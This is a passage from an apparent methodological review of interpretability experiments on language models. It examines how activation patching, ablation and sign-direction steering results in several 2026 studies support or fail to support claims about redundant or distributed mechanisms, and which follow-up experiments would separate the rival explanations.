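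A low fix rate is just as ambiguous. If a model never learned a fact, it has no working signal to restore, so failing to fix the answer doesn't show that the mechanism needs several components at once. A fair test of sufficiency and necessity needs the model to answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Sandoval's two prompt formats for comparing 9.8 with 9.11 came close to meeting this condition.

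### When restoring works and removing doesn't

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, built such pairs by changing the examples in the prompt. The model saw eight labelled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and then had to label a new one. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", Pythia-1B, a small open model, got every description of a dog wrong. With a balanced mix of labels, it got 56% right.

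Liu then patched activations from the balanced prompt into the "cat"-only prompt, replacing the attention output of three of the model's 16 layers at the last token. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced prompt, and Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%. But the average recovery across all 560 possible sets of three layers was 18%, and only 1.4% of the sets exceeded 80%.

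Patching four of the model's 128 attention heads recovered 87.6%. But when Liu zeroed the heads that seemed to promote the wrong label, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the balanced prompts fell. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, and that redundant pathways compensate when the heads are missing.

The results don't establish this, for three reasons. First, Liu patched and ablated different sets of heads. Liu patched the four heads that had worked best in patching, but chose the heads to ablate by direct logit attribution, which measures a component's direct effect on a token's score. Liu names two of the ablated heads, and only one of them is among the four patched heads.

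Second, the patch supplied information from balanced examples, while zeroing supplies none. If a head helps the model produce whichever label is correct, setting it to zero removes support for both "dog" and "cat". The wrong label would then stay ahead even if the model had no backup pathway.

Third, the removal test in the toy circuits starts from a run in which the model is right. Ablating the heads in the balanced prompts was such a test, and it lowered accuracy, contrary to the prediction in the "either is enough" row. A better test of redundancy would put the four heads' "cat"-only values into the balanced run. If the model still answered correctly, the remaining components would be enough.

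Liu's counts also leave out most possible breaks. The test used only descriptions of the animal missing from the labels, because a model that always answers "cat" already gets every cat right. A patch that restores balanced behaviour would probably break some of those correct answers.

### The sign-error study

Agarwal and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in a way that makes breaks informative. They tested Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B on 4×4 matrix determinants and integration by parts. A determinant is a number found by adding and subtracting products of the matrix's entries, and integration by parts is a calculus method in which each step introduces a new minus sign. They collected 3,253 solutions, some correct and some with a single wrong sign. They used 1,000 to choose layers and a direction, and held back 2,253 for testing.

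To build the direction d, they took the output weights for "−", subtracted those for "+", and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the output h of two late layers in each model:

new h = h − α(h·d)d

The product h·d measures how far the layer's output leans towards minus. Setting α = 1 removes this lean, and setting α = 3 reverses and doubles it.

The researchers recorded six predictions for each model before scoring its held-out cases, nearly all with a numerical pass mark. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. Four of the six failures came from Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. The researchers correctly predicted that the interventions would fail on Phi-4. They added the steering test for Llama's determinants later and label it exploratory.

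The results for determinants at α = 3, with both batches combined, were:

| Model | Wrong minus signs flipped | Wrong plus signs flipped | Right minus signs broken | Right plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
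| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

Llama gave the clearest result on integration by parts. The intervention flipped most of the wrong minus signs and broke all the right ones. It changed none of the 13 wrong or 46 right plus signs.

### Breaks that support a causal claim

Three hypotheses about the direction predict different breaks. If it represented error, removing it would fix wrong signs and leave right ones alone. If it represented "minus", removing it would change minus signs, right or wrong, and leave plus signs alone. If the intervention merely damaged the model, it would break signs of every kind.

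Llama's integration results match the second hypothesis. The researchers could predict which right answers would break, so the broken minus signs are evidence for the causal claim. But they also count against using the intervention to correct the model's answers.

The pattern is less consistent on determinants. All of Llama's correct plus signs stayed the same, but 29 of its 68 wrong ones flipped, so the intervention didn't act only on minus signs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models to what the late layers do. In Qwen, two late layers push towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes, so removing their push can't weaken a plus sign. In Llama, the last of the chosen layers strengthens whichever sign is already ahead, so an intervention there can weaken either sign.

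The damage was much wider in Mistral, which lost 42 of 53 right plus signs on determinants and 79 of 85 on integration. Random directions of matched size broke no right answers in 5,100 tests across the five models, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough to explain the damage. But a random direction is a weak control here. The researchers built d from the output weights for the two signs, so changing it near the end of the network alters their scores almost directly, while a random direction hardly affects the difference between them.

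Of Llama's 42 flips in the first column of the table, 33 corrected the sign and nine reversed a sign that was already right. For Mistral, the figures were 52 and ten. The researchers replayed the model's existing text and scored only the sign token, so a corrected sign doesn't guarantee a correct solution. They also ran a small trial in which the models continued writing freely. Its results agreed with the main results, but at high intervention strengths the solutions often ended without a readable answer.

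### One layer at a time, then five together

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the models write the sign redundantly by removing the direction from single layers and then from five chosen layers at once. Removing it from one layer usually had little effect, but removing it from all five often had a large one. They call this "the signature of redundant writing" and suggest that the other layers compensate when the direction is removed from one.

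A plain sum of small contributions would also produce this result. The published figures allow a rough check. For each model, the study gives the strongest and second-strongest effects of a single layer. None of the other three layers can exceed the second, so the five separate effects can't add up to more than the strongest plus four times the second. The table compares this limit with the joint effect, measured as the average change in the wrong sign's lead on held-out errors:

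| Model and task | Strongest layer | Second | Limit for a sum of five | Five together | Random sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, integration | −3.46 | −2.62 | −13.94 | −7.09 | −0.29 |
| Llama, determinants | −1.79 | −1.39 | −7.35 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Gemma, determinants | −0.52 | −0.38 | −2.04 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Qwen, determinants | −0.46 | −0.42 | −2.14 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Phi-4, determinants | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.89 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

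Llama's and Gemma's joint effects are within the limit, so they could be the sum of the layers' separate effects, without any compensation. Qwen's exceeds the limit by about 0.4 logits, which suggests that its layers overlap or compensate a little. The limit is loose, and the effects of all five layers would allow a stricter test. Still, these figures are better evidence that several layers contribute than that any one would be enough alone.

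The averages also don't show how many answers changed. In Mistral, removing the direction from all five layers lowered the average lead on determinants by only 0.32 logits, but 11 of 142 signs flipped, compared with an expected four for random sets of layers. Those 11 had modest leads, so a small change was enough to flip them.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4 had a low flip rate even though steering changed its scores a great deal. At α = 3, steering lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by an average of 8.8 logits, more than in any other model. The flip rate was low because the wrong sign started much further ahead. In the first batch, its median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

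Agarwal and colleagues also attribute the resistance to the number of layers involved. Fifteen of Phi-4's MLP layers support the written sign, as measured by direct logit attribution, and the two steered layers supply only 19% of that support. If the contributions add up, reversing those two layers at α = 3 should cut the lead by roughly half (3 × 19% = 57%, or less after counting the attention heads). In the first batch, steering cut it by about 42%. A cut of that size leaves the lead positive, so the sign can't reverse.

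Stronger steering at a single layer (α = 12) did flip signs. It flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors at one layer and 29 of 40 integration errors at another. A random direction had almost no effect at any strength. Phi-4 therefore does respond to the direction, and a test at α = 3 alone would have been misleading. But on the integration problems, the average push at α = 12 was larger than the largest lead in the set. A push that large overrides the model's decision and gives little information about how the model normally makes it.

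Other results fit the fifteen-layer explanation less well. When the researchers replaced the output of all 15 layers with averages, the lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 logits, much less than a plain sum predicts. Removing the direction from random sets of five layers also had a larger effect than removing it from the chosen five, as the table shows. The researchers acknowledge that the ablations don't single out any component in Phi-4.

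Other components may have compensated for the missing layers, or the ablation may have left much of the signal in place. Phi-4 wrote a minus sign in 94 of the 111 determinant cases in the first batch. If the averages used as replacement values came from similar cases, they would still have pushed towards minus. Ahmad and colleagues raise this objection about dose. The large margins are well established, but the claim that fifteen layers write the sign redundantly rests mainly on attribution.

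### When patching finds no single location

Failing to find one important layer is weak evidence that a mechanism is distributed across many layers. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) declines to infer a distributed mechanism from such a failure. The study added either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Marín then patched the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time.

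In Llama-2-13B the average effect was about zero, and in Mistral 7B no group of layers consistently restored the right answer. Marín says that many small contributions could explain this, but so could a local mechanism that patching single layers fails to detect. Patching several consecutive layers together, or changing specific directions, might distinguish these explanations.

The two runs also differ only in their last token, so their activations are identical at all earlier positions. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position, as the paper describes, should therefore fully restore the right score at every layer, just as Gupta and colleagues' whole-layer patches restored the clean prediction. An effect near zero suggests that the patch didn't work as described, in which case the result isn't evidence about where the mechanism is.

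A third model did show full recovery at every layer, but Marín attributed this to a coding error and excluded the model. A working patch should produce full recovery, although the 138% recovery on some questions points to some kind of error.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion from a larger set of interventions. The researchers trained blocks of input vectors that each make a model perform one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number to the left. The blocks worked well alone. Average accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply two operations in one call, but at least 88.2% when a second call applied the second operation to the first call's output.

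Copying in an internal state from a successful run raised accuracy by at least ten points in 19 of 30 settings. Replacing selected activations with averages changed nothing in any of 32 settings. This resembles the "either is enough" pattern, but the researchers don't infer redundancy. They say the results could be explained by distributed interactions, locations they didn't test, or interventions that don't reproduce what happens in a normal run. Restoring an answer shows that the copied state can help, but it doesn't show that the model failed because that state was missing.

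The same caution applies to the medical triage study, where Basu and colleagues suggest that distributed knowledge helps explain why their interventions failed.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each rival explanation for a lopsided or null result predicts the outcome of a further experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention was too weak | Raise the strength in steps | Flips increase with the chosen direction but not with random ones |
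| One group had larger margins | Compare right and wrong answers with equal leads | The difference between fix and break rates shrinks |
| There are more wrong answers than right ones | Apply a random control that changes as many answers | The control shows a similar imbalance |
| Unnatural activations damaged the model | Repeat with matched random components and with values from real runs | Random components do similar harm, and realistic values do less |
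| Any of several components is enough | Remove them separately and together | The joint effect is larger than the separate effects combined |
| Many components add up | Remove them separately and together | The joint effect equals the separate effects combined |

A curve of effect against intervention strength should show both scores and answers. If the score changes steadily while no answers change, as in much of Phi-4's data, the intervention is affecting the mechanism but not enough to overcome the margin. If neither changes at any reasonable strength, the direction or the location is probably wrong. The highest strengths are the least informative, because a large enough push along the output direction for "plus" would make almost any model write a plus sign.

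Comparing answers with equal leads would help interpret one of the most lopsided results in the sign-error study. On Qwen's integration problems, steering flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 right ones. But the same method broke 66 of 159 right minus signs on Qwen's determinants, so the integration figures alone don't show that the direction separates errors from right answers. If the right signs on the integration problems had larger leads than the wrong ones, an equal push would produce the imbalance even if the direction didn't distinguish right from wrong.

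Chance is a less likely explanation in that study because randomly switching between two signs fixes and breaks answers at equal rates. With more options, an excess of breaks needs a control before it counts as evidence that a component is necessary.

Controls also have to match what the patch contains. Agarwal and colleagues copied Llama's average activation from correct determinant solutions into wrong ones, and at one late layer this flipped 27 of 189 wrong signs. But the correct solutions contained a different mix of plus and minus signs from the wrong ones. When the researchers used only correct solutions with the same written sign, the patch flipped eight, and the wrong sign's average lead grew. Most of the apparent repair came from the mix of signs, not from anything specific to correct solutions.
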